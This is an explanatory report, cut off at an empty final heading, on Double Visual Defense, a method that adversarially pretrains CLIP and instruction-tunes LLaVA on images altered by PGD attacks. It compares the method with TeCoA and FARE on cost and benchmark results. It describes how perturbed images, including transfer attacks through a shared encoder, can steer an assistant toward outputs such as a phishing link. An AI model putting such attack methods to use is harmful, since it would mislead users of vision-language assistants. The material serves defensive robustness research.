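# Double Visual Defense: training CLIP and LLaVA on adversarial images

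## Adversarial images and the earlier ways of hardening CLIP

Double Visual Defense is a method of training vision-language models, which take both images and text, so that small malicious changes to an image are less likely to mislead them. It comes from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied the method to CLIP, which matches images with text, and LLaVA, an assistant that answers questions about images and contains part of CLIP. Many other systems use these two models.

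Other researchers had tried to harden CLIP by giving the finished model a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, on manipulated pictures. Wang and colleagues asked whether it works better to train on manipulated pictures in every phase, from the start of CLIP's training to the last stage of LLaVA's, and whether the resulting models would stay as useful on ordinary pictures.

### CLIP and LLaVA

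CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two neural networks. A vision encoder turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it.

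In each training step the model receives a batch of N images and their N captions. That allows N × N pairings, of which only N are genuine. Training raises the cosine similarity of the genuine pairs (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) and lowers it for all the others. Write $f$ for the vision encoder and $g$ for the text encoder. The loss for image $x_i$ with caption $t_i$ is then

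$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(f(x_i), g(t_i))/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(f(x_i), g(t_j))/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the share of the total score that goes to the right caption, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one. The model also learns $\tau$, which controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the share. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

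A model trained in this way can sort pictures into categories chosen after training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each category, and CLIP picks the sentence whose vector is closest in angle to the picture's. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples ResNet-50 was trained on.

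In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues joined CLIP's vision encoder to a language model, Vicuna, to make an assistant called LLaVA. The encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors, and a trainable matrix converts each one into the kind of vector that Vicuna uses for words. Vicuna then processes these vectors together with the user's question and produces an answer word by word. LLaVA-1.5, the version relevant here, replaces the matrix with a two-layer network (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024). In the standard recipe, the vision encoder is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the other parts train.

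Everything the language model receives about a picture therefore comes through CLIP. If altered pixels lead the encoder to produce the vectors of some other scene, no later part of the system can check them against the original picture. Mao and Yang (2023), in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, called CLIP "a single point of failure" for this reason. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made adversarial images against OpenFlamingo, an assistant that connects the same CLIP encoder to a different language model, and then gave those images to LLaVA. LLaVA's CIDEr score, which measures how well its captions agree with human ones, fell from 115.5 on unaltered images to 25.5 on these. Images made against LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. An attacker without access to an assistant can thus do much of the damage by working on another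 one that shares its encoder.

### What the attacker may change

A digital picture stores each pixel as three brightness values, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. An attack radius (ε) of 4/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 4. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124, and a value of 2 anywhere from 0 to 6, since values can't go below 0. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attacker may choose a different change for each. Researchers call this an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which caps the largest single change but not how many values change.

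Schlarmann and colleagues judged changes at radius 2/255 to be completely imperceptible, and thought an attentive user could notice them at 4/255. Changes at 2/255 were enough to reduce plain CLIP's accuracy to 0% or 0.1% on all fourteen classification datasets they tested.

To find harmful changes, the attacker uses the model's own gradients. In a white-box attack, where the attacker has the model's weights, it is possible to compute for every pixel value whether a slight increase would raise or lower the model's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this computation and moves the image a little each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

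$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $L$ is the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range.

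Suppose the red value is again 120, the radius is 4/255 and the step size is 1/255. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises the value to 121. Three more steps in the same direction bring it to 124. A fifth would raise it to 125, so the projection sets it back to 124. All the other values in the picture change at the same time, each according to its own gradient. PGD-10 takes ten such steps, each followed by the projection. An attacker who wants a particular output, such as a sentence with a link to a phishing site, uses the loss on that sentence and takes steps that lower it instead of raising it.

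PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the radius. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses were close together for each image. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, their evidence came from small pictures of handwritten digits and simple objects, a very different setting from CLIP's, and later researchers have kept building stronger attacks.

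### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Its objective, in the form Mądry and colleagues gave it, is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization finds the permitted change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible for a given image and the current weights. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the average loss on these worst-case images low. In practice, the trainer approximates the maximum with PGD, attacking each batch, updating the weights on the attacked images, and then using the updated weights to attack the next batch. If the true maximum were small, no permitted attack could succeed. Because PGD only approximates it, the trained model has to be tested against stronger attacks afterwards.

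With PGD-10, the method needs ten extra gradient computations before the ordinary one in every update. Wang and colleagues put the usual additional computation at 5 to 10 times that of normal training.

Standard adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP only slightly more robust and much less accurate on clean images. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2023), it raised a small CLIP model's accuracy on attacked images from 6.6% to 10.6%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 64.6% to 18.5%. *Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025) attributes this drop to the labels. Standard training treats each category as a number with no connection to any text, so the vision encoder drifts out of alignment with the text encoder, and zero-shot classification depends on that alignment.

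### TeCoA: staying close to the right words

Mao and colleagues had proposed a remedy in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), keeps the text encoder in the training objective. It turns each category name into a sentence $c_k$, such as "a photo of a dog", and fine-tunes the vision encoder so that an attacked picture still lands nearest to the sentence for its correct category. For a picture $x$ of category $y$, the loss is

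$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x,y) = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(f(x), g(c_y)))}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(f(x), g(c_k)))}$$

This is close to CLIP's own loss, with the $K$ category sentences in place of the captions in a batch. PGD searches for the image change that maximizes the loss, and the training update then reduces it. On the same small model, TeCoA reached 38.2% accuracy on attacked images and 56.0% on clean ones. That is a large improvement on standard adversarial training, but clean accuracy still drops by more than eight points.

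Schlarmann and colleagues identified two flaws in the loss. The first is that it covers only ImageNet's categories. Training can therefore distort how the encoder relates images to any other text, so a model can do well on ImageNet and badly at recognizing car models or flower species.

The other flaw is that TeCoA's loss ignores the vectors' length. It uses cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, so it treats (3, 4) and (30, 40) as identical, and fine-tuning can stretch or shrink the vectors without penalty. This does not affect zero-shot classification, but LLaVA uses the vectors without rescaling them, and its connecting network was trained on vectors with the lengths that the original CLIP produced.

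### FARE: staying close to the original CLIP

Schlarmann and colleagues designed their own method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), to avoid both problems. It uses neither labels nor text. A frozen copy of the original encoder, $f_{\text{org}}$, supplies the target:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f(z) - f_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

PGD searches for the attacked picture $z$ whose vector under the new encoder is farthest from the original CLIP's vector for the clean picture. Training then moves the new encoder's output for $z$ back towards that original vector. The clean picture is itself a permitted choice of $z$, so a low loss also means that the new encoder gives clean pictures almost the same vectors as the old one did. Because the distance measures length as well as direction, the FARE encoder can replace the CLIP encoder in a finished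 LLaVA without any retraining.

The paper also proves a bound. For any text $t$, the cosine similarity between picture and text changes by at most

$$\frac{2}{\|f_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}\,\|f(x) - f_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2$$

so a picture whose vector has barely moved keeps its relation to every possible text, including categories absent from ImageNet. The bound is only useful where the movement is small, however, and training enforces that on ImageNet photographs alone. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the FARE encoder trained at radius 4/255 fell from the original's 62.6% to 18.3% on clean pictures.

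Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, compared the two training attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images by measuring the cosine similarity between each attacked picture and two texts, its category label and a full caption. TeCoA's attack cut the similarity to the label from 0.285 to 0.120, but the similarity to the caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. FARE's attack cut the label similarity less, to 0.170, and the caption similarity more, to 0.157. TeCoA thus mainly trains CLIP to resist attacks on the category name, which fits its trouble with other datasets. Waseda and colleagues, who were proposing their own caption-based method, argued that FARE also has a weakness, because its attack uses no text while real attackers usually target some text.

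### What a short fine-tuning costs

Mao and colleagues had trained only a small encoder, at radius 1/255. To compare the two methods fairly inside LLaVA, Schlarmann and colleagues used each to train the larger encoder that LLaVA uses, with two passes over ImageNet and PGD-10 attacks. A superscript gives the training radius, so FARE⁴ is the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. Wang and colleagues later compared their own encoders with these. The classification columns below average 13 datasets other than ImageNet. The LLaVA columns average two captioning and two question-answering tasks. These averages mix CIDEr scores with accuracies, so they are useful only for ranking the encoders.

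| Vision encoder | Classification, clean (%) | Classification, attacked at 4/255 (%) | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA² | 60.0 | 27.0 | 61.6 | 19.0 |
| FARE² | 67.0 | 20.5 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 54.2 | 31.9 | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 61.1 | 32.4 | 65.0 | 26.3 |

FARE's advantage is mostly in clean scores. Under attack the two methods are close, and in classification TeCoA² beats FARE² by 6.5 points. With either method, training at the larger radius increases robustness but lowers clean performance. On clean images, TeCoA² scored 80.2% on ImageNet, up from the original CLIP's 74.9%, but lost an average of 13 points on other datasets, as one would expect of a model that has overfitted to its fine-tuning data. The losses may also extend beyond the usual benchmarks. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports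 that in tests on natural variation rather than attacks, robust CLIP did worse than plain CLIP in most cases.

Schlarmann and colleagues kept the fine-tuning this short to save money. OpenAI trained CLIP with 32 passes over 400 million images, or 12.8 billion images in all, while two passes over ImageNet come to about 2.6 million. Even with the extra work of PGD-10, they estimated that their fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used for the original training. Repeating all of CLIP's training with the same attack would have cost thousands of times as much as the fine-tuning.

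Wang and colleagues blame the losses on ImageNet, which they consider too narrow to replace the web-scale data of the original training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) later gave a similar explanation, arguing that fine-tuning on a classification dataset differs so much from CLIP's pretraining that it weakens the encoder and limits how well robustness transfers. Its method still relies on fine-tuning, which takes less compute than adversarial pretraining, but uses image-text pairs from the web, according to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026). Narrow data and short training are thus separate possible causes of the losses, and Double Visual Defense changes both at once.

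## Pretraining CLIP on attacked images

To make ΔCLIP, Wang and colleagues trained a new vision encoder from scratch instead of starting from OpenAI's model, and they attacked the images at every step. Training used 5.76 billion samples, compared with about 2.6 million in the fine-tuning by Schlarmann and colleagues. Much of the recipe is designed to save compute, because attacking that many images at full size would have required an enormous amount of it.

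### The adversarial contrastive loss

The objective puts CLIP's own contrastive loss, $L_{\text{con}}$, inside the min-max form of adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta^I}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; L_{\text{con}}(x+\delta,\; y)$$

Here $x$ is a batch of images, $y$ is their captions, $\delta$ contains a separate change for each image, and $\theta^I$ is the weights of the vision encoder. The attack searches for changes that make the model pair images with the wrong captions. The update then trains the encoder to pair the changed images with the right captions.

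Suppose a batch has two pairs, a dog and a boat, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01. Before the attack, the dog picture has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the boat's. Dividing by $\tau$ turns the gap of 0.05 into 5, which gives the right caption 99.3% of the score. If the attack lowers the similarity with the dog caption to 0.27 and raises the similarity with the boat caption to 0.29, the right caption's share drops to 12% and the loss rises from 0.007 to 2.1. A real batch contains many more wrong captions, and the attack can push the picture towards any of them.

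ΔCLIP's captions change with every batch and can describe anything found on the web, unlike TeCoA's fixed category sentences. The loss also compares each caption with every image in the batch, so the most damaging change to one image depends on the changes to the others. The attack therefore has to optimize the changes to all the images together, as *Finetune Like You Pretrain* notes about its own version of this loss.

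### Captions and the text encoder

The images come from DataComp-1B, a public collection of about 1.3 billion image-text pairs from the web. Half of the training captions are the original web texts. The other half are synthetic captions from Recap-DataComp-1B, a recaptioned version of the collection. Wang and colleagues added these to give the encoder richer descriptions.

They also added a second loss, taken from the CoCa model, which trains the system to write an image's caption word by word as well as to pick out the right caption from others. This helped on both clean and attacked images in early experiments, but they published no figures, so it is unclear how much captioning contributes to the final model. It is also unclear whether the attack targets the captioning loss, because their formula for the attack includes only the contrastive loss.

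The text encoder was trained beforehand on clean data, with the same schedule, and then frozen. "From scratch" therefore refers to the vision encoder, which learns to match the frozen encoder's text vectors.

### Three stages of training

Most of the training uses small images and weak attacks, followed by larger images and stronger attacks on far fewer samples at the end. The last column of the table below is an estimate, explained further down.

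| Stage | Image size (pixels) | Samples | Attack | Radius | Patch-passes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 5.12 billion | PGD-2 | 4/255 | 0.98 trillion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 512 million | PGD-3 | 4/255 | 0.52 trillion |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 128 million | PGD-4 | 8/255 | 0.37 trillion |

This plan comes from AdvXL, an earlier method from the same University of California group for training robust image classifiers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested its parts on a small ImageNet classifier in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Shrinking the images from 224 to 112 pixels during the main phase cut that phase's compute by three-quarters, while accuracy under a 20-step attack fell only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one attack step instead of three in the main phase halved the remaining compute and left accuracy under attack at 52.5%.

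These savings depend on a short final phase with full-size images and three attack steps. Without this phase, robust accuracy was 39.3%. Using the same extra compute for a longer main phase worked much worse.

AdvXL also used a frozen text encoder from ordinary CLIP training when it learned from web data. The encoder's size hardly affected robust accuracy, which was 62.2% or 62.3% with all three sizes that Wang and colleagues tried. But AdvXL finished by tuning on ImageNet's labels, which produces a classifier for 1,000 categories. ΔCLIP trains on web pairs to the end, so it remains a general model for matching images and text. Its third stage uses 336-pixel images because LLaVA-1.5 does.

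### What the training cost

Wang and colleagues reported the hardware and training time but not the total computation. The figures that follow are this report's rough estimates, based on their training schedule.

ΔCLIP's encoder is a ViT-H/14, a "huge" vision transformer that cuts each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. An image 112 pixels on a side has 64 patches, one of 224 pixels has 256, and one of 336 pixels has 576. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches. It also grows with the number of attack steps, since each update with PGD-k, an attack of k steps, takes k + 1 passes through the network. This fits the relative compute of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 that Wang and colleagues gave for AdvXL with one, two and three attack steps.

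If a patch-pass is one patch going through the network once, stage 1 takes 5.12 billion samples × 64 patches × 3 passes, or 0.98 trillion patch-passes. The three stages together take about 1.9 trillion. Stage 3 accounts for a fifth of that total but only 2% of the samples.

The same schedule without attacks would take 0.53 trillion patch-passes, so the attacks multiply the compute by about 3.5. Running every sample at 336 pixels with PGD-4 would take 16.6 trillion, about nine times as much as the staged schedule. The estimate leaves out the captioning component and the earlier training of the text encoder. If that earlier run used a vision encoder of the same size, it would have added roughly another 0.53 trillion.

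Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a cluster of Google's AI chips. The 512 is the number of processor cores, and each chip has two, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v4* documentation. The cluster therefore has 256 chips, which makes a week of training about 43,000 chip-hours.

Two passes over ImageNet with PGD-10, as in TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴, take about 7 billion patch-passes, roughly 260 times fewer than ΔCLIP's training. Those models also use the smaller L/14 encoder, which does about half as much work per patch, so the difference in compute is closer to 500-fold. At the same speed, the cluster that trained ΔCLIP in a week would finish one of those fine-tuning runs in about 20 minutes. A well-funded academic group could afford a week on 256 chips, but few people who want a more robust CLIP could repeat the training for their own model.

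### Zero-shot results

Wang and colleagues compared the models on 15 classification datasets. None of the models was trained specifically on these datasets, except TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴, which were fine-tuned on ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 random images per dataset with two strong variants of PGD at radius 4/255. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percent accuracy on clean images, then on attacked images. OpenAI's model scored 0% on every dataset under attack, so the table shows only its clean accuracy. The last row averages all 15 datasets, including five not shown.

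| Dataset | OpenAI CLIP, clean | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 74.8 / 60.0 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 77.5 | 19.8 / 3.0 | 23.7 / 2.6 | 46.1 / 21.6 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and so on) | 89.1 | 74.4 / 41.9 | 80.2 / 40.7 | 91.3 / 81.5 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 71.7 | 39.6 / 13.1 | 43.9 / 9.7 | 63.3 / 42.9 |
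| Stanford Cars | 79.4 | 37.8 / 8.5 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 91.7 / 88.0 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 33.3 | 11.8 / 2.0 | 22.0 / 2.4 | 40.3 / 30.4 |
| Flowers | 78.2 | 38.4 / 12.4 | 58.0 / 12.2 | 77.0 / 66.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures) | 74.4 | 48.8 / 18.0 | 55.2 / 16.3 | 78.1 / 43.8 |
| Pets | 93.6 | 76.1 / 55.2 | 87.1 / 50.8 | 92.1 / 78.6 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61.4 | 22.5 / 6.5 | 18.2 / 11.1 | 37.8 / 5.0 |
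| Average of 15 | 73.4 | 50.5 / 25.0 | 56.4 / 23.8 | 71.2 / 54.6 |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP matches TeCoA⁴'s clean accuracy and beats it by 17.5 points under attack. The gap is much wider on datasets that the older models never trained on. Attacks lower ΔCLIP's accuracy on Stanford Cars by less than four points, to 88.0%, which is almost seven times FARE⁴'s score. On clean images, ΔCLIP's average accuracy is about two points below that of OpenAI's model, while the fine-tuned models lose 17 points or more.

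ΔCLIP is also better than OpenAI's model at retrieval, which means finding the picture that matches a caption, or the reverse. On the COCO dataset, it found the right picture 49.2% of the time, compared with 37.1% for OpenAI's model. These tests used only clean images.

On ImageNet-A, ΔCLIP's clean accuracy is more than 31 points below that of OpenAI's model. Training on attacked images may not be the cause, because OpenCLIP, an ordinary CLIP model trained on a public web collection, scored 46.5%, almost the same as ΔCLIP. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data tends to produce good results on ImageNet-A.

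ΔCLIP's poor result on EuroSAT is harder to dismiss. It scored 37.8% on clean images, compared with 62.3% for OpenCLIP and 61.4% for OpenAI's model. Under attack it scored 5.0%, less than half of FARE⁴'s 11.1%. EuroSAT has ten categories, so random guessing would score about 10%, and none of these models is usefully robust on it.

### Does fine-tuning overfit to ImageNet?

The zero-shot scores are consistent with Wang and colleagues' explanation that the older methods overfit to ImageNet. TeCoA⁴ started from an OpenAI model that scored 75.5% on clean ImageNet pictures, and its training lowered that score by less than a point. But its score fell from 70.8% to 19.8% on ImageNet-A and from 68.9% to 39.6% on ObjectNet, although both datasets show many of the same kinds of object as ImageNet. The short training could also have caused these drops.

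*Finetune Like You Pretrain* contains a more direct test. Its method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes a small CLIP model on one million image-text pairs from the web, slightly fewer images than ImageNet has, with a contrastive loss like ΔCLIP's. The comparison model, trained with TeCoA, had the same starting point and the same attack budget of 1/255. Averaged over three attacks, AdvFLYP's accuracy on attacked Stanford Cars images was 23.8%, compared with 13.1% for TeCoA, but its accuracy on attacked EuroSAT satellite images was only 5.2%, compared with 14.1%. ΔCLIP also does better than FARE⁴ on cars and worse on satellite images, which suggests that the web data causes both differences.

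The same experiments give a clearer sign of overfitting. PMG-AFT, a variant of TeCoA that penalizes outputs that differ from the original CLIP's, reached 39.4% on attacked ImageNet images, while AdvFLYP with its own added penalties reached 31.2%. But AdvFLYP was ahead by 0.3 to 1.5 points on four related datasets with pictures from other sources, so some of what these methods gain on ImageNet evidently doesn't carry over to other pictures. PMG-AFT also scored higher on clean ImageNet than the original CLIP (61.7% against 59.8%), even though it had trained on attacked images.

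The researchers also tried keeping ImageNet's images and changing only the loss and the captions, using contrastive fine-tuning with captions written by another AI model. The resulting model was more robust than those from earlier methods but less robust than the one trained on image-text pairs from the web.

The overfitting explanation is therefore probably right, but it doesn't account for the size of ΔCLIP's lead. Across 14 datasets, switching from TeCoA to the basic version of AdvFLYP improved robust accuracy by only 2.6 points, from 33.0% to 35.6%. ΔCLIP's average lead over TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ is about 30 points. The two experiments used different models and attack strengths, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that most of ΔCLIP's gain comes from something other than replacing ImageNet with an equal number of web images.

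### What else differs from the older models

ΔCLIP differs from TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ in several ways besides its much longer adversarial training, which is the obvious candidate explanation for their different results. It has a larger encoder (H/14 instead of L/14), takes larger images (336 pixels instead of 224), was trained on a different web collection with partly synthetic captions, and finished training at twice their attack radius.

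Encoder size seems to matter little in short fine-tuning. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied FARE at radius 2/255 to both sizes and measured 47.6% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images with L/14 and 48.4% with H/14. Size may matter more with more data. In Wang and colleagues' AdvXL experiments, H/14 beat a large encoder by 0.2 points when both were trained on ImageNet, but by 2.2 points when both were trained on a collection about ten times larger. Resolution also has a modest effect. One of the older classifiers in their comparison improved from 57.7% to 59.4% accuracy under attack when tested on 320-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones.

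The choice of web dataset can change individual scores considerably. OpenCLIP, which had no defensive training, scored 89.6% on clean Stanford Cars images, against 77.9% for the OpenAI model of the same size and resolution. Since FARE⁴ started from OpenAI's model, part of ΔCLIP's advantage on cars probably comes from its pretraining data rather than from training on attacked images.

The training radius could matter most. Doubling it from 2/255 to 4/255 raised accuracy on ImageNet images attacked at 4/255 from 17.4% to 35.4% for FARE and from 35.7% to 42.5% for TeCoA. ΔCLIP's last stage used 8/255, but Wang and colleagues included no fine-tuned model trained at that radius. Such a model might have been more robust than FARE⁴, although it would probably have lost more clean accuracy.

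The zero-shot scores show that ΔCLIP is a much better robust model than its predecessors, but not how much of the improvement comes from attacking images throughout pretraining. Measuring that would require comparing it with an ordinary H/14 model trained on the same data and then fine-tuned at 8/255, which Wang and colleagues did not report. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, later concluded that large-scale adversarial pretraining on images and text, not scale alone, was the critical factor.

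### The released models and the undefended text encoder

Wang and colleagues published code on GitHub at zw615/Double_Visual_Defense. It includes code for evaluating both kinds of model and training Δ²LLaVA, but not for pretraining ΔCLIP. Anyone repeating the pretraining would have to rebuild it from the paper, perhaps starting from the public AdvXL code.

The weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under a licence that allows reuse with attribution. One model's name indicates an L/14 encoder with 224-pixel images, but Wang, Xie and colleagues describe it as an H/14 model with 336-pixel images. Users should check which one they downloaded. If it is the smaller model, it matches TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ in size and resolution, and would allow a fairer comparison than the published one.

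None of this training protects CLIP's text encoder. This doesn't affect LLaVA, which doesn't use that encoder, but it matters in classification and image search, where an attacker may be able to alter the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed LEAF to harden the text encoder against small spelling changes. Like FARE, but with text instead of images, LEAF trains a new encoder to give a misspelled sentence the same vector that the original encoder gave the correct one.

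To find a damaging misspelling, LEAF first tries a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the sentence's vector most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the vector most. During training it rejects changes that create a new English word, since these could alter the meaning. Without that rule, the model's performance on images dropped considerably.

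With a FARE vision encoder, LEAF raised accuracy in sorting news articles by topic from 44.5% to 63.2% when an attacker could change one character. Accuracy on attacked ImageNet images fell from 47.6% to 46.0%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the text and vision encoders separately and did not test attacks that change the image and the text together.

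## Instruction tuning LLaVA on attacked images

Putting ΔCLIP into LLaVA protects only the image encoder, which turns pictures into vectors. Attacks still distort those vectors a little, and neither the language model nor the network connecting it to the encoder has been trained to handle the distortion. Wang and colleagues therefore also attacked the images while training LLaVA to answer questions, and called the result Δ²LLaVA. They trained ΔLLaVA with the same encoder but on ordinary images. Comparing the two gives an idea of how much training on attacked images adds.

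### Attacking the answer

Instruction tuning trains LLaVA on pictures with questions and correct answers. For a picture $x$, a question $q$ and an answer made up of the words $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{inst}}(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\phi\left(y_t \mid f(x), q, y_{<t}\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the encoder's output, $\phi$ is the assistant's weights, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the correct answer that comes before word $t$. The loss is low when the model gives each correct next word a high probability. The adversarial version has the same min-max form as ΔCLIP's pretraining:

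$$\min_\phi \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L_{\text{inst}}(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Suppose the correct answer is "a red bus", and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. Their product is 0.68, so the loss is 0.38. If an attack on the picture lowers the probabilities to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the product falls to 0.06 and the loss rises to 2.8. The training update then makes "a red bus" more probable for the attacked picture.

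PGD finds the change by following gradients from the answer back through the language model and the encoder to the pixels, so it searches for changes that spoil that answer. FARE's attack does not depend on what the assistant writes.

### Recipe and cost

LLaVA-1.5 training has two stages. The first trains the connecting network on 558,000 captioned images, and the second trains the assistant on about 665,000 instruction examples. Wang and colleagues' code includes attacks for both stages. They advise against starting the second stage with a connecting network trained on clean images, because such a network is not robust.

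Δ²LLaVA has two versions. Δ²LLaVA⁴ was trained against PGD-3 at radius 4/255, and Δ²LLaVA⁸ against PGD-5 at radius 8/255. To save memory, both use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the language model's large weight matrices unchanged and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. The standard recipe keeps the vision encoder frozen, but Wang and colleagues also train it, at one-twentieth of the base learning rate (the step size for each update). Δ²LLaVA therefore differs from ΔLLaVA both because it was tuned on attacked images and because its encoder changed during tuning.

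Training with PGD-3 attacks takes about four times as much compute as training without attacks, and PGD-5 takes about six times as much. Δ²LLaVA⁸ took about a day and a half on 32 A5000 GPUs, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours. Many university groups could manage that if someone else had already trained the robust encoder.

### What each defence adds

Wang and colleagues tested the assistants on two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, and two question-answering datasets, VQAv2 and TextVQA. The questions in TextVQA are about writing in the pictures. Each cell below gives the score on clean images, then under attack at 4/255, then at 8/255. The captioning scores are CIDEr, and the question-answering scores are percent accuracy.

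| Assistant | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, OpenAI CLIP | 121.7 / 4.4 / 2.6 | 78.8 / 2.3 / 1.1 | 71.5 / 0.3 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| LLaVA, TeCoA⁴ | 94.0 / 41.1 / 25.0 | 50.9 / 22.5 / 14.9 | 61.8 / 31.3 / 22.4 | 19.5 / 10.5 / 5.1 |
| LLaVA, FARE⁴ | 106.8 / 52.8 / 30.4 | 62.6 / 30.0 / 16.4 | 66.4 / 30.5 / 20.7 | 26.2 / 10.2 / 4.2 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 62.2 / 44.6 | 74.8 / 59.6 / 41.1 | 42.7 / 29.8 / 17.7 |
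| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 116.6 / 104.4 / 79.8 | 78.0 / 63.3 / 47.2 | 73.8 / 64.9 / 43.9 | 43.3 / 31.1 / 19.4 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 | 66.0 / 57.0 / 45.0 | 69.5 / 61.0 / 52.4 | 38.2 / 32.4 / 22.5 |

Most of the improvement comes with the new encoder. On COCO at 4/255, the score rises from 52.8 with FARE⁴ to 100.1 with ΔLLaVA, and adversarial tuning adds only 4.3 points in Δ²LLaVA⁴. The tuning matters more for question answering under a stronger attack. On VQAv2 at 8/255, accuracy rises from 20.7% with FARE⁴ to 41.1% with ΔLLaVA and 52.4% with Δ²LLaVA⁸, so the tuning accounts for more than a third of the gain.

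Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The attacked scores come from 500 random samples per dataset, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about two points. But Δ²LLaVA⁴ beats ΔLLaVA in all eight attacked comparisons, so its advantage is probably real.

Training at the larger radius can lower scores under weaker attacks. At 4/255, Δ²LLaVA⁸ scores 95.4 on COCO and 57.0 on Flickr30k, about five points below ΔLLaVA on each. It loses a smaller share of its COCO score to the attack (12%, against 17% for ΔLLaVA), but its clean score is 11.5 points lower. Its greater stability makes up for that only at 8/255.

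The encoder's share of the gain may also include some benefit from retraining. ΔLLaVA's language model was trained with ΔCLIP, whereas the FARE encoder of Schlarmann and colleagues can replace the encoder in an already trained LLaVA. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they retrained LLaVA with the TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ encoders. They probably didn't, because their clean scores with these encoders average 56.6 and 65.5 over the four tasks, close to the 55.2 and 65.0 that Schlarmann and colleagues measured without retraining.

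### The price on clean images

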